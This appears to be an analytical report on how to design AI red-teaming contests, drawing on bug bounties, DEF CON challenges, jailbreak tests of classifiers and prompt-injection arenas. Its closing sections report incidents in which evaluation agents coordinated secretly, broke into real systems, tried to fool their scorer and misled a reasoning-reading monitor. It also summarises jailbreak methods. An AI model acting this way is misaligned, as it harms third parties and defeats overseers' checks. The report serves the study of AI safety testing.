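Organisers can reduce the problem by having a program check what the agent did, as in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. They can also use a second judge for the final scores and hide its verdicts from participants. Delaying all feedback until the end would make the judge harder to exploit, but would also hinder honest participants from improving their attacks.

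Human judges don't solve the problem if they are told to count the wrong thing. In the Amazon contest, three cybersecurity experts judged each conversation that the automatic check for insecure code had not already counted. Reading all the code would have been slow and prone to error, so the organisers told them to focus on the attacker's intent. If the request was malicious and the assistant replied with any code, the attack counted as a success. An assistant asked for a virus could therefore lose a point for writing a harmless program that prints "hello".

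#### What appeals correct

In the Agent Red Teaming Challenge, participants who thought the automatic judge had wrongly rejected an attack could ask for a human review. The UK AI Security Institute handled these appeals. If a reviewer accepted the attack, Gray Swan used the original submission time for the first-break prizes, so participants did not lose their place because of the judge's mistake. Nasr and colleagues also used human judges for appeals.

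Appeals are especially useful for unusual attacks, which an automatic judge may be more likely to score wrongly. Without appeals, participants might learn to avoid attacks the judge doesn't recognise, and the organisers would lose some of the findings they most want.

However, appeals correct only wrongful rejections, because nobody appeals against a success. Suppose a contest has 100,000 attempts, of which 1,000 really succeed. The judge misses 10% of the real successes and wrongly passes 0.5% of the failures, so it records 1,395 successes, of which 900 are real and 495 are false. If participants appeal against every wrongful rejection and win, the total rises to 1,495. It now includes all the real successes, but it is even further from the correct total of 1,000.

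Rivals would have a reason to challenge each other's false successes, particularly when they share a fixed pool of money. But Gray Swan's rules required participants to keep their attacks private until 30 days after the contest, which prevented rivals from checking them but also discouraged copying.

The organisers could instead ask people to recheck a random sample of accepted attacks. In the example, about 66 out of a sample of 200 would be false, so the organisers could estimate that about a third of the 1,495 successes were not real. They could also check every attack that was about to win a large prize. A contest inside a company may have few enough accepted attacks for somebody to check them all.

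## Is it better to add time or to add people?

An organiser who can afford 1,000 hours of testing could give 1,000 people an hour each or 50 people 20 hours each. More people bring more ideas, but each has to learn how the system behaves before finding failures that are hard to find. More time lets people build on what they have learned, though they may eventually run out of ideas. None of the organisers discussed here randomly assigned people to long and short contests, so the evidence comes from bounties and contests that also differed in other ways.

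### Thirty-five bug bounties

The most detailed figures come from ordinary software. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied the rewards that 35 public bounties on HackerOne had paid up to February 2016. Most programmes had a rush of finds within weeks of opening, followed by a long decline. If *t* is the time since launch, the typical rate of discovery fell roughly in proportion to *t*^−0.4, so in the tenth week it was about 40% of what it had been in the first. Adding up the weeks gives

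total finds after time *T* ∝ *T*^0.6.

Doubling the length of a programme therefore multiplies its finds by 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

Maillart and colleagues also compared programmes of different sizes. The number of bugs found rose in proportion to the number of researchers to the power 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. To find twice as many bugs, a programme would need either 1.9 times as many researchers or 3.2 times as long. If both rules held at once, and the rule for weeks also applied to hours, the 1,000 people with an hour each would find about 4.5 times as much as the 50 people with 20 hours each.

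There are good reasons to doubt that answer.

#### The return on extra people

Suppose two groups of 100 people attack identical copies of a chatbot without talking to each other. Together they can't find more failures than the sum of what each group finds, and they will find fewer if some of the failures are the same. Doubling the number of people who work independently can therefore at most double the number of failures found, so something else must explain part of the factor of 2.1.

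Researchers may help each other, and Maillart and colleagues think each active researcher attracts others. But the larger programmes probably also had more bugs to find. In a separate analysis of monthly reports, the companies with the most popular websites received more reports, as did those that paid more per bug. The comparison also doesn't hold time constant, because programmes that had been open longer had more time to collect both researchers and bugs.

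The way the study counted people may matter even more. Its data were rewards, so people who searched and found nothing presumably do not appear in them. If 1,000 people searched a product and 100 of them found one bug each, the data would show 100 people and 100 bugs. If 2,000 people searched and 120 of them found one bug each, the data would show 120 people and 120 bugs. Both cases give one bug per counted person, even though the second thousand people added only 20 bugs.

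#### The return on extra time

The rule for time is probably too pessimistic, because people leave. By the sixth week, the fitted rate of discovery is about half that of the first. If half the researchers had also left by then, each remaining researcher would still be finding bugs at the same rate as in the first week. Maillart and colleagues had no data on the hours people worked, so they could not tell whether discovery slowed because fewer bugs were left or because fewer people were looking.

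They found signs that people were moving to newer programmes. In their simplest analysis, each existing programme received about 1.2 fewer reports in a month for every new programme that opened that month. Older programmes lost fewer reports. When they compared each programme with itself over time, the estimated loss fell to zero at an age of about 16 months, although the evidence for this decline is fairly weak. Some programmes didn't follow the general pattern. Twitter's rate of discovery hardly fell, and that of VKontakte, a Russian social network, peaked months after launch.

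Switching to another programme made financial sense for researchers. Later bugs in the same programme paid more, but not enough to make up for the falling chance of finding one. According to the fitted curves, of every 1,000 researchers who found one bug in a programme, only about 14 found a tenth in that programme. When bugs are counted across all the programmes, the figure is about 89.

Maillart and colleagues conclude that each researcher has a particular set of skills and way of thinking, and so soon runs out of flaws they can find in any one product. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new people instead of keeping the ones who have done well. In the later Google study, however, much of the improvement after the pay rise came from people who had taken part before. Both findings can hold if a large product such as Google's keeps changing, because veterans then have new code to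 search. Veterans don't have this advantage when an AI model stays the same for the whole contest.

A bounty also has no deadline, unlike a contest, and it normally pays once for each bug. In Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, successes rose almost in a straight line, but repeats of an old trick counted too. The exponent of 0.6 therefore probably doesn't describe a contest that pays for every success. The bounty data are good evidence that a launch brings a rush of finds and that few people find many bugs in one product, but much weaker evidence that doubling the number of people beats doubling the time.

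### Fifty minutes at DEF CON

The organisers of the 2023 contest at DEF CON had to choose between longer sessions and more participants. They had 156 laptops, two and a half days and a queue of about 2,500 people on the opening day. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, they gave each participant 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 tasks as possible. If all 2,244 participants used one full session, the total was 1,870 hours, which would have given 156 people, one per laptop, about 12 hours each.

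*Generative Red Team Challenge*, a set of slides with the organisers' initial data, reports 17,469 conversations and 6,384 submissions. The judges accepted 2,702 submissions, or 42%, although the slides give the rate as 45.39%. Testing time averaged about 42 minutes per accepted submission.

The 50-minute sessions at DEF CON spread the results widely because nobody could get very far ahead. The three winners together had 58 accepted submissions, 2% of the total, whereas a few dozen people did most of the attacking in Gray Swan's Arena. Short sessions are good for an organiser who wants many points of view, but they also stopped the best attackers at DEF CON from using most of what they knew.

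Participants tended to choose tasks with a clear goal. They held 2,350 conversations trying to get a hidden credit card number and 1,668 trying to get a wrong answer to a sum, but only 191 on the overcorrection task, which required showing that a model treated a majority and a minority group inconsistently. Success rates also varied by task. ITPro Today reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty maths, 61% for invented geography and 45% for false legal information.

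The methods were mostly simple. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organisers' later report, which found that role-play, requests for a story and false claims of authority all worked well. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* describes a participant who posed as a historian with a doctorate and insisted that the First Amendment protects a right to violence, until the model agreed. An 11-year-old got detailed directions to a volcano that doesn't exist.

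These are real failures, and a user could cause some of them by accident. But a single false statement doesn't show how often a model makes such statements, and 50 minutes was hardly enough time to find out. The organisers also hid the models' names, and the dataset they analysed did not record which developer's model produced each reply. Some models had little safety training while others had extra filters, so the accepted submissions are weak evidence of how hard any one model was to break.

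Even simple findings could be hard to judge. One task was to make a model say that some people are less valuable than others, and a participant got a model to say that doctors are more valuable than other professionals. The expert graders disagreed about whether this was a failure.

### Two days at DEF CON

A year later, AI Village's *Announcing Generative Red Team 2 at DEF CON 32* described the 2023 event as a search for single examples of bad behaviour and said that participants would now carry out proper evaluations. The target was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a safety filter called WildGuard. Participants had to find something wrong with the model card, the document that states what the model is for and how well it performs.

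Some claims in model cards are statistical, and disproving them takes many samples. The CSET researcher who won the prize for best single submission gives the example of a claim that a model refuses at least 95% of toxic questions about minority groups. If a participant asks 20 such questions and the model answers two, that proves little, because a model with a 95% refusal rate would answer two or more about a quarter of the time. The chance that such a model would answer 40 or more out of 400 is less than one in 10,000. For the highest award, a participant had to show a substantial flaw in this way, over hundreds of samples.

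| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 2,244 | 495 |
| Time available | 50 minutes each | Two days |
| Target | Eight developers' models | One model with a filter |
| Task | 21 set tasks | Any flaw in the model card |
| Submissions | 6,384 | 200 |
| Accepted | 2,702 | No total published |
| Prizes | Three graphics cards worth about $4,500 each | $7,400 in cash |

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), the organisers' account, doesn't give the number of accepted reports, but the $7,400 paid in total could have covered at most 14 top awards of $500. The real number of top awards must have been lower, because the total also covered many awards of $50. AI Village had paid more than 20 bounties after the first half-day of judging, mostly for jailbreaks.

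Most reports were attempts to get past the filter, and the judges sent most of them back at the first stage, usually because they showed only one instance of a known weakness. But the contest also produced findings that would have been hard to establish in 50 minutes. The CSET researcher asked the model for help with laws that did not exist, such as an "AI Sanitation Bill" for Nevada, and it described them in detail. The judges wanted 20 different prompts, so the researcher added 12 to the original eight and resubmitted. The organisers then changed the model card to say the model was not a substitute for professional advice.

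Another participant, a security engineer, began by submitting single jailbreaks and was annoyed when the judges rejected them. After several discussions with the judges, the engineer learned to show that a weakness was systematic, and eventually won $2,350. McGregor and colleagues think the engineer would have given up without the early $50 awards. So the two days gave people time to learn why a report was rejected and improve it, as well as more time to search.

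#### What the comparison can't settle

Comparing the 2023 and 2024 contests doesn't show whether a few people with more time find deeper failures than many people with less, because the organisers also changed the standard of evidence, the target, the tasks and the prizes. Participants would probably have submitted almost nothing if they had been given 50 minutes each under the 2024 rules, and they might have submitted thousands more wrong sums if they had been given two days under the 2023 rules.

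The rules also changed during the 2024 contest. The organisers multiplied the top award by ten, added the $50 level, and then stopped paying the $50 for jailbreaks because people could mass-produce them. The CSET researcher's first successful attack had used Japanese and Korean, but on the second day the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble with languages like these.

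The English rule made judging possible, but it may have hidden some of the easiest failures. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes an exercise in Singapore where participants took 1.09 hours and tried 58 techniques to extract protected information from a model in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked at once. This is only one example, but a longer contest in English would not have found the Khmer failure. Hiring a judge who reads Khmer might have been a better use of the money than adding time or participants.

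The number of judges can also limit how many people are worth adding. McGregor and colleagues compare each of the 200 reports to a scientific paper that needs a small peer review. If the organisers had doubled the number of participants without adding judges, they would have had to review reports less carefully or reply more slowly, and the best reports depended on quick replies.

### Thousands of hours on one problem

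Anthropic's tests of its jailbreak classifiers in 2024 and 2025 show what longer searches can find. These classifiers are separate models that read a chatbot's inputs and outputs and block anything they classify as harmful. Anthropic tested whether anyone could find a universal jailbreak that would get detailed answers to nearly all the questions on a list of forbidden questions about weapons.

For the first test, Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 of them actively took part over two months. The paper on the same work, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), estimates that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. Nobody got answers to more than six that were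 about as detailed as an unguarded model's.

One report did seem to succeed, but a software mistake had let participants see up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had flagged the text. Anthropic did not count this as a jailbreak of the classifiers, though a real attacker would have used it.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a week-long test to the public, with eight questions about chemical weapons.

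| | Invited test | Public test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 183 | 339 |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Estimated hours | 4,720 | 3,700 |
| Hours per person | 26 | 11 |
| Questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had a universal jailbreak, another had something close to one, and the other two used approaches that did not qualify. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The figure of 339 is also the number of people who passed the first question, so it may leave out people who tried and failed. If it does, the average time per person was less than 11 hours.

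#### More people, or better luck?

Nearly twice as many people succeeded in the public test, and in fewer hours, but adding people may not be the reason. The public test had fewer questions and a narrower subject, and an automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic points out that a criminal would have to try the recipe to learn this. The invited test also used an early prototype that refused many harmless questions, which probably made it harder to break.

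Luck could explain the difference as well. Suppose that the two systems were equally hard and that every hour of work had the same small chance of producing a universal jailbreak. If the rate was one in 3,700 hours, as in the public test, the chance of finding none in *H* hours is

*e*^(−*H*/3,700).

For 4,720 hours this is 28%, so the invited group could easily have failed where the public group succeeded, even if the people, the rules and the system had been the same.

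*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer version of the safeguards, which nobody broke on all eight questions in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. The same formula gives a 63% chance of that outcome even if the new version were no better than the one in the public test. With no successes in *H* hours, a developer can rule out (with 95% confidence) only success rates higher than about one per *H*/3 hours, or one per 570 hours here. The newer safeguards may well be much stronger, but 1,700 hours of testing is too little to show it.

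#### When hours are not interchangeable

The formula gives a newcomer's hour the same value as the twentieth hour of someone who knows the system. The two are unlikely to be equally useful for finding a universal jailbreak, which has to work across questions. The people who succeeded in the public test may have spent the first five days learning what the classifiers would block. But Anthropic announced the cash prizes on the third day, so some of them may not have started seriously until then.

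If an attack takes at least 15 hours of practice to develop, 1,000 people with an hour each will never find it, while 50 people with 20 hours each have a chance. If an attack takes ten minutes but depends on an unusual idea, the 1,000 people are the better choice. The organisers of DEF CON's 2023 contest mostly asked for failures that can be found quickly, while Anthropic asked for one that takes longer. An organiser who wants both kinds could run a short contest for everybody, then pay the people with the most promising leads to continue for a few weeks. This would suit a company with a fixed number of staff, since few of them could leave their normal work for long.

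When a test stops also affects its result. If Anthropic had closed the public test after five days, it would have reported that nobody had answered all eight questions, although participants had probably spent a couple of thousand hours on it by then. A report of "no jailbreak found" should therefore give the number of people and the hours each spent, as well as the total hours.

### How long does a jailbreak take?

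Breaking an ordinary chatbot used to take far less time. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, recalls that participants in the company's first contest in September 2024 broke some open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but a clever participant could usually break them within about a day. Fredrikson thinks models have since become substantially more robust.

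These times don't form a clear trend with Anthropic's figures. Gray Swan's participants needed to produce a particular forbidden output, while Anthropic's needed one approach that worked on a whole list. One day of elapsed time may also include the work of hundreds of people. For a fair comparison, organisers would have to use the same goal and count the hours each person worked before their first success, including the hours of people who never succeeded.

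Total hours can also make a search look more thorough than it was. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, says that two outside firms spent 1,500 hours attacking its model Beam. They covered 13 types of harm, from biological weapons to copyright, so an even split would have given each about 115 hours. Anthropic's invited participants spent about 40 times that on ten questions. Reflection's testing also took place throughout Beam's development, with later versions trained on earlier failures, so only some of the 1,500 hours went into attacking the final model.

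### One long contest or several short ones

If discovery slows down after a launch, an organiser might find more by running several short contests instead of one long one. Under the rule from the HackerOne bounties, a 12-week contest would find 12^0.6, or about 4.4, times as much as a one-week contest. Three four-week contests would each find 2.3 times as much as a one-week contest, for a total of 6.9 times, which is 55% more than the single 12-week contest.

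The calculation works only if each launch is a fresh start. A second contest on the same model with the same tasks might bring back the crowd, but many of the easy failures would already have been found. Maillart and colleagues recommend drawing attention to major changes in a product because new code contains new bugs. The AI equivalent would be a new version of the model, new tools for it to use, or new scenarios.

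Gray Swan now does something like this. According to Reflection's report, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena has become a recurring contest, with rounds in late 2025, early 2026, and then April, June, July and August. On 20 October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched its platform with Indirect Prompt Injection Black, a three-week contest with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection. Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November while letting participants continue with the old ones. This seems a sensible compromise, although Gray Swan has not published a comparison with a contest that releases everything at the start.

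Repeated contests also let developers fix failures and check whether the fixes hold. In Anthropic's public test, by contrast, the classifiers stayed the same all week, so participants could gradually work out how to beat them. In practice, Anthropic could have watched for people who kept triggering the classifiers and updated its defences. Keeping the classifiers fixed is better for measuring how long they take to break, but changing them during the test would be closer to what an attacker would face.

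The length of a round should depend on how long the most difficult failure of interest is likely to take to find, which an organiser can estimate from a trial with a few experts. If Anthropic had split its test into five-day rounds and changed the safeguards between them, nobody would have had time to get through all eight questions.

#### Keeping people interested

Frequent contests need people willing to keep coming back. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people can now attack the leading models, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot. The top participant on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Gray Swan's online community grew to about 15,000 members and has not shrunk, but Fredrikson says it would have shrunk without a lot of work by the company.

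Gray Swan is trying to train replacements. The new platform has challenges for beginners and training certificates, and the best performers can get invitations to paid testing. Gray Swan's *Proving Ground* offers new exercises every Wednesday as practice for the larger contests. If this works, repeated contests could add people and experience at once. But overlapping contests may take participants from each other, as new bounties did on HackerOne. The organiser of one contest would not notice that its extra finds had meant fewer finds in another.

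#### Models that join late

Contestants also reuse old attacks on new models, which makes results hard to compare. Suppose contestants spend three weeks attacking model A and develop 40 attacks that work on it. The organizers then add model B for the last week. If a quarter of those attacks also work on B, contestants can break it ten times on the first morning, even if it is a harder target than A was at the start. The attack success rate on B then depends partly on how much practice contestants had on A.

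Contestants also have less time to develop attacks specifically for B, which has the opposite effect. Both effects apply to GPT-5.1, which was added late to the first Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The success rate of attacks on it could be too high or too low compared with the rates for models that were there throughout, and nobody can tell which from the rate alone.

Copying also happens between contests. Gray Swan's ban on sharing jailbreaks limits copying during a round, but it normally ends once the company has awarded all the prizes, so everyone may know the best attacks by the next round. Gray Swan also trained an automated attacker called Shade partly on techniques from its contests, and used it to test Beam with up to 200 attempts per scenario. In its report, Reflection warns readers to be careful when comparing models on the prompt-injection tests, because Gray Swan had trained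 the attacker against Claude models.

An organiser could partly solve this by recording when each attack first worked and on which model, then counting the attacks that contestants carried over separately from those they developed for the new model. Keeping one unchanged model in every round would also help. If the success rate against that model rises from 3% to 6%, the attackers have improved or the scenarios have become easier, so a similar rise for a newer model is not evidence that its safeguards have got worse.

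## What does a contest run inside a company miss?

A company that holds a contest for its own staff can let them attack a model before release, read its internal activity and search the records of what it has done. It can also keep the results secret until engineers have fixed the failures. But the entrants may all have learned the same ways of attacking a model. They also work for the company their findings could embarrass, and they need its permission to publish.

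To see what staff miss, a company would need staff and outsiders to attack the same model separately. Anthropic's sabotage game tested a staff researcher without an outside rival, and OpenAI's security sprint in November 2026 put staff and outsiders on the same side. Web browsers are a more useful comparison because their developers record who reported each security flaw.

### Who finds which browser bugs?

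Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs*, studied the records of Firefox and Chromium, the open-source project behind Google Chrome. They separated reports by staff from reports by outsiders, and flaws in stable releases, which ordinary people use, from flaws in development releases, which mostly testers use.

| | Chromium | Firefox |
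|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff and their tools | 13,137 | 4,229 |
| Reports from outsiders | 12,221 | 1,837 |
| Staff reports about stable releases | 50.1% | 45.9% |
| Outsiders' reports about stable releases | 78.9% | 57.8% |
| Flaws in stable releases found more than once | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| Flaws in development releases found more than once | 4.3% | 12.4% |

Staff and outsiders reported different mixes of flaws. In Chromium, staff most often reported errors in which the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, while outsiders most often reported the use of memory the program had already released. In Firefox, staff found the most flaws in the part that speeds up JavaScript, while outsiders found the most in the part that handles the structure of web pages. Outsiders also reported more of the critical flaws in both browsers.

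Some of this difference arises because the two groups look at different versions. When Atefi and colleagues considered only stable releases, the most common type of flaw was the same for both groups in each browser. The mix of flaw types still differed significantly, but with thousands of reports even a small difference can be statistically significant. The "staff" group also includes ClusterFuzz, Google's automated fuzzer, so the study compares outsiders with a company's whole testing operation, not just its employees.

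Staff also usually see new code first. If they fix a flaw during development, no outsider can report it in the stable release, so the two groups would report different flaws even if they were equally good at finding all of them. This makes it hard to tell whether outsiders think differently. Their reports are just as useful, though, because a new flaw found in a stable release is generally one that the company's testing missed.

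#### Flaws found twice

More than 90% of the flaws in Chromium's stable releases had only one reporter. Staff might have found some of the outsiders' flaws later if those flaws had not already been fixed. Chromium's developers took an average of 81 days to fix a flaw in a stable release and 12 days to fix one in a development release. Stable releases also had 1,297 outsiders reporting flaws, compared with 198 for development releases. Even with so many more people and so much more time, the rate of repeat finds was only about twice as high in stable releases. Atefi and colleagues conclude that the flaws left in stable releases are harder to find.

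The figures don't include a count of the flaws that both staff and outsiders found, so they can't be used for a capture–recapture estimate of how many flaws both groups missed.

Critical flaws were among the most likely to be found by a second person, perhaps because they earn higher rewards. But in Chromium, people also found low-severity flaws again more often than moderate- or high-severity ones. Atefi and colleagues suggest that many low-severity flaws are easy to find.

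Outsiders don't necessarily find the flaws criminals would use, either. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 flaws in Chromium and 18 in Firefox that attackers had exploited. Outsiders rarely reported flaws in the part of Firefox that attackers exploited most often. Eighteen cases are too few to generalize about criminals, but a company should not assume that adding outsiders will make its contest resemble a real attack.

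Finding a flaw early also doesn't guarantee a quick repair. Firefox's developers took longer to fix flaws in development releases (103 days) than in stable ones (74 days).

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. The testers were experienced but worked outside the company that built the models, so the exercise gives some idea of what a skilled outside team adds when it has different tests and less access.

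OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models. Anthropic had relaxed some of the external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. The Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but they resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. On questions designed to provoke false statements, they refused to answer up to 70% of the time, and their accuracy was still low when they did answer. In one test, Opus 4 revealed a password even though it had recognised the attempt to extract it and explained that it should not reveal it.

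Some of the tests probably favoured Claude. For one test of conflicting instructions, people had developed the prompts by attacking OpenAI's models, and OpenAI then replayed them word for word on Claude. Claude may have done well partly because nobody had written attacks for it. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models much better and had more access to them.

Anthropic found no serious misalignment in OpenAI's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). OpenAI's o3 was the most robust. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely than o3 to help with misuse, and some of their replies contained detailed instructions for making drugs.

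#### Did OpenAI already know?

OpenAI replied that it was generally already working on the weaknesses Anthropic had found, such as helping with misuse and flattering users. It had also found before then that o3 and its other reasoning models did well. Some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects outside OpenAI's usual priorities, including whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". OpenAI valued these mostly as extra evidence about how its models behave in unfamiliar situations.

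According to this account, the exchange mostly confirmed problems that were already known. But OpenAI wrote the account after seeing Anthropic's results, and a company can be working on misuse in general without knowing that a particular request gets a recipe for a drug. OpenAI also can't say whether Anthropic already knew about Claude's refusals.

The companies could have settled this if, before the tests began, each had given a third party a sealed list of the failures it already knew about. The third party could then have counted how many of the other company's findings were not on that list. A company running an internal contest could use the same method to find out what invited outsiders add.

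### Failures without an attacker

In 2026, during automated tests of hacking ability, agents from both companies broke into real computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. No red-teamer was trying to cause these failures.

In July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on tasks from ExploitGym. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, and use only the vulnerability named in its task. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent six days investigating at OpenAI with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other on a shared system. About 700 of them later joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

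Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the permitted way. They worked out the flags they needed to submit, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how the flags were obtained.

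According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, no model had ever solved 22% of the tasks, and those tasks made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that could have solved its task in an hour had less reason to look for help. Agents that had more room to reason were also more likely to join in.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and on 30 July disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. It described a fourth in September. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner. Each agent received a fictional target and was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, the agent uploaded a harmful package to a public software library. In another, agents attacked a real company with the same name as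 their fictional target. Each run involved a single agent and lasted between about 10 and 34 hours.

Anthropic first thought these were mostly operational mistakes, because the models' written reasoning often described the internet as a simulation. After further tests, it concluded that the models had explained away good evidence that the systems were real, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

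### Why a short contest would probably miss them

A success in a contest such as Gray Swan's shows that someone who wants an agent to misbehave can make it do so. It provides little evidence about what the agent does when its user gives it an ordinary task that turns out to be impossible.

The organisers also have to think of a behaviour before they can ask participants to cause it. Anthropic acknowledges that it had never tested a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. This is close to Schelling's point that you can't list the things that would never occur to you, except that the surprising move came from the model instead of a human opponent.

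Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could easily reproduce similar behaviour. It built a simulated exercise with no permitted solution and ran it 150 times. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded the harmful package, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated auditor was trying to bring out bad behaviour. The models were also correct when they concluded the setting was fake. Even so, the main obstacle before the incidents seems to have been choosing the right scenario, since the failure was easy to see once the scenario existed.

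Running more of the usual tests would have been a slow way to find the break-ins. The first three incidents involved six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, an organiser who watched 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of seeing one. Most of the runs presumably lacked the combination of conditions that led to the break-ins, so the low rate doesn't mean that the models were nearly always careful.

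Time is another problem. A 50-minute session, like those at DEF CON in 2023, is much shorter than even the shortest of Anthropic's runs. Participants could start from a saved point late in a run, but somebody would first have to identify a run worth saving.

The features that make a contest fair can hide this kind of failure. Organisers give every participant an identical, separate copy of the model so that one person's work doesn't affect another's. OpenAI's agents could cooperate only because they shared a system that didn't isolate them. Organisers also try to remove broken tasks, which annoy participants, but broken tasks were a major reason the agents misbehaved.

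#### A contest to design the situation

Participants could instead write situations for an agent to work in. For example, a participant might ask an agent to update a club's membership list, withhold the password it needs, and leave another member's password in a nearby file. The agent would work for a day without further instructions. The participant would score if the agent did something harmful that nobody asked for, such as logging in as the other member.

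Anthropic's researchers already do something similar without a contest. According to Anthropic's alignment blog, they think of settings where an agent's failure could do harm, write them as simulated deployments, and run them with Petri. A contest could bring in people who know other settings, such as a hospital receptionist or a warehouse manager. The contest would still depend on imagination, but less than a list of named behaviours does, because participants would have to think of only the difficulty, not how the agent will respond to it.

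Judging would take a lot of time. A judge can check a prompt injection in a few seconds, but would have to look through a day of the AI's actions to find the harmful one. The organisers could ask participants to point out the harmful action, but a participant who overlooked it would get no credit, and the organisers might never see it.

### Access to the records

Staff are much better placed than outside contestants to review what agents have already done. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. No public contest could have done this, and most companies would have good reasons not to share the transcripts, which can contain other organisations' private data and details of unreleased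 models.

Preparing for an outside investigation helped Anthropic find an incident it had missed. Its first search had overlooked a set of transcripts, which staff came across in August while collecting material for METR, which was about to start its own investigation. The transcripts contained the fourth incident, which dated from January.

More access can also mislead the people or programs that have it. When one of Anthropic's monitors could read Mythos 5's reasoning, which kept describing the setting as simulated, it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions during the incident. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. Staff who read a model's explanation before its actions might be misled in the same way, so an internal contest could have some judges read only the actions.

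#### How independent can an investigator be?

METR's work at OpenAI shows how much outsiders depend on the company once they need this kind of access. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 in computing credits. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigation excluded earlier events during training and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

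METR began with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. On a later visit, METR received a broader set that brought the total to about 1,300, and it expanded and revised its findings. An outside team that stopped after the first visit would have published a less accurate account and might not have known it.

OpenAI cited intellectual property as its reason for several of the limits. For example, METR's private report contained more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. METR was satisfied that nothing important to its conclusions was missing, apart from omissions it points out. METR also could not test the main model involved, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted after the incident.

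METR had too many long transcripts for people to read, so it relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Some of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed.

METR also acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls during drafting, but it stands by its conclusions. According to the news site The Decoder, METR has called for fuller independent investigations that also trace misbehaviour to its causes in training, which it thinks could take weeks or months.

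### Had anyone already noticed?

People at a company can find a problem and still fail to prevent an incident, as happened at OpenAI. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and others reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using a message board in an ExploitGym run. The staff on call decided that the run did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reports.

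After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the compromised system offline, made some repairs and restarted the tests on 7 July. The next day, agents found another way to exchange messages. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the message board, and that some early signs could have led to a quicker response.

A contest might therefore have found the message board a second time and changed nothing. But it might have helped if a winning report had reached someone with the authority to stop the tests. The outcome would have depended on who read the report and what they could do, and a company can decide both separately from the contest's prizes or length.

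In 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, expert testers had told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt slightly off", but the company went ahead because the users who had tried the update liked it. In a contest that required evidence, the testers might have turned their vague worry into 20 clear examples, or the judges might have rejected it because it didn't match a behaviour on their list.

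Anthropic's case is more of a miss. Its staff had seen milder versions of the same behaviour, such as a model finding excuses for fixing prices in a simulated business, but its pre-release tests gave no sign of anything this severe. Outsiders would not necessarily have done better, because outside testing had not prevented this sort of failure either. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from its own testing of Mythos 5.

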